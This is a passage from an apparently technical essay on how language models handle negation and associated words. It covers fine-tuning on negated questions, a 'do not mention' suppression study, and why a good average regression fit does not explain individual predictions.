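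The models also have favourite alternatives, and they repeat the original answer more often when it is the favourite. Standard fine-tuning on negated questions made this much worse. Gemma 3 12B then changed its answer in 97% of cases on the kind of question used for training, but a single answer made up about 92% of its responses within a typical category, compared with 9% before. When that favourite was also the original answer, the model changed it in only 19% of cases, down from 34%. Fine-tuning had taught the model something close to a fixed contribution for "not". This gave a high average score, but a fixed contribution favours the same answer whatever the original was, so it fails when the two are the same.

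Yoon and colleagues had more success by training the model to exaggerate its existing response to negation, especially where it had been confident. This also brought the rate of changed answers to 97%, and the most common answer made up only about 13% of responses.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that accuracy also depends heavily on whether the same negation is written as a prefix or as the word "not".

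Telling a model not to mention something also affects the word and its associates differently. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, asked Llama 3.1 8B for descriptions, for example of an arctic environment. The model named the target concept, such as a white bear, in 48% of outputs when told to include it, 10% when the prompt didn't mention it, and none when told not to mention it. Its outputs in the last case were still slightly closer in meaning to the concept than when the prompt didn't mention it, by 0.012 on a similarity scale that runs up to 1.

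So "do not mention" reversed the effect on the word itself but not on related content. The difference is small, and the zero may be an artifact, because the paper excludes outputs that name the concept from its analyses of suppression. If it excluded them before counting, the count had to be zero. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) studies the same effect with words that a model must keep secret, and measures whether another model can detect the secret word in the first model's unrelated creative writing.

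### Average behaviour and single predictions

The additive rule can be wrong about every negated sentence and still fit a large sample of ordinary text well. For example, if a model's log-probabilities have a variance of 9 across the sample, and the rule is off by 4 logits in the 2% of cases where the sentence contains a negation, these errors add 0.02 × 16 = 0.32 to the average squared error. This lowers R² by less than 0.04.

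With the same variance, an R² of 0.5 leaves a typical error of 2.1, or a factor of about 8 in the probability of a word. Much of the variation that the three-factor regression explains is also between common and rare words. Word frequency correctly predicts that "the" is usually more likely than "trout", but we learn more about context from the log-odds of "trout" over "car" after "pond". A regression that predicts the first kind of difference well may predict the second badly.

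A good average fit can't identify the cause of a single prediction either. In ordinary text, association and an understanding of events usually favour the same word, so predicting "doctor" after "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" is equally good evidence for both. Likewise, the ΔLP regressions on OPT-125M show that associated words tend to get more credit, but not why the model predicted a particular word.

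Even a striking example of leakage may be a coincidence. In one prompt from Gonen and colleagues, a woman gets cold feet before speaking and stays at home the next day because of an injury. GPT-4o completes the prompt by saying she got hurt in her "ankle". "Feet" may have leaked into the answer, but an ankle is also a common place to get hurt. To test this, we could replace "got cold feet" with "lost her nerve" and measure how much the probability of "ankle" falls.
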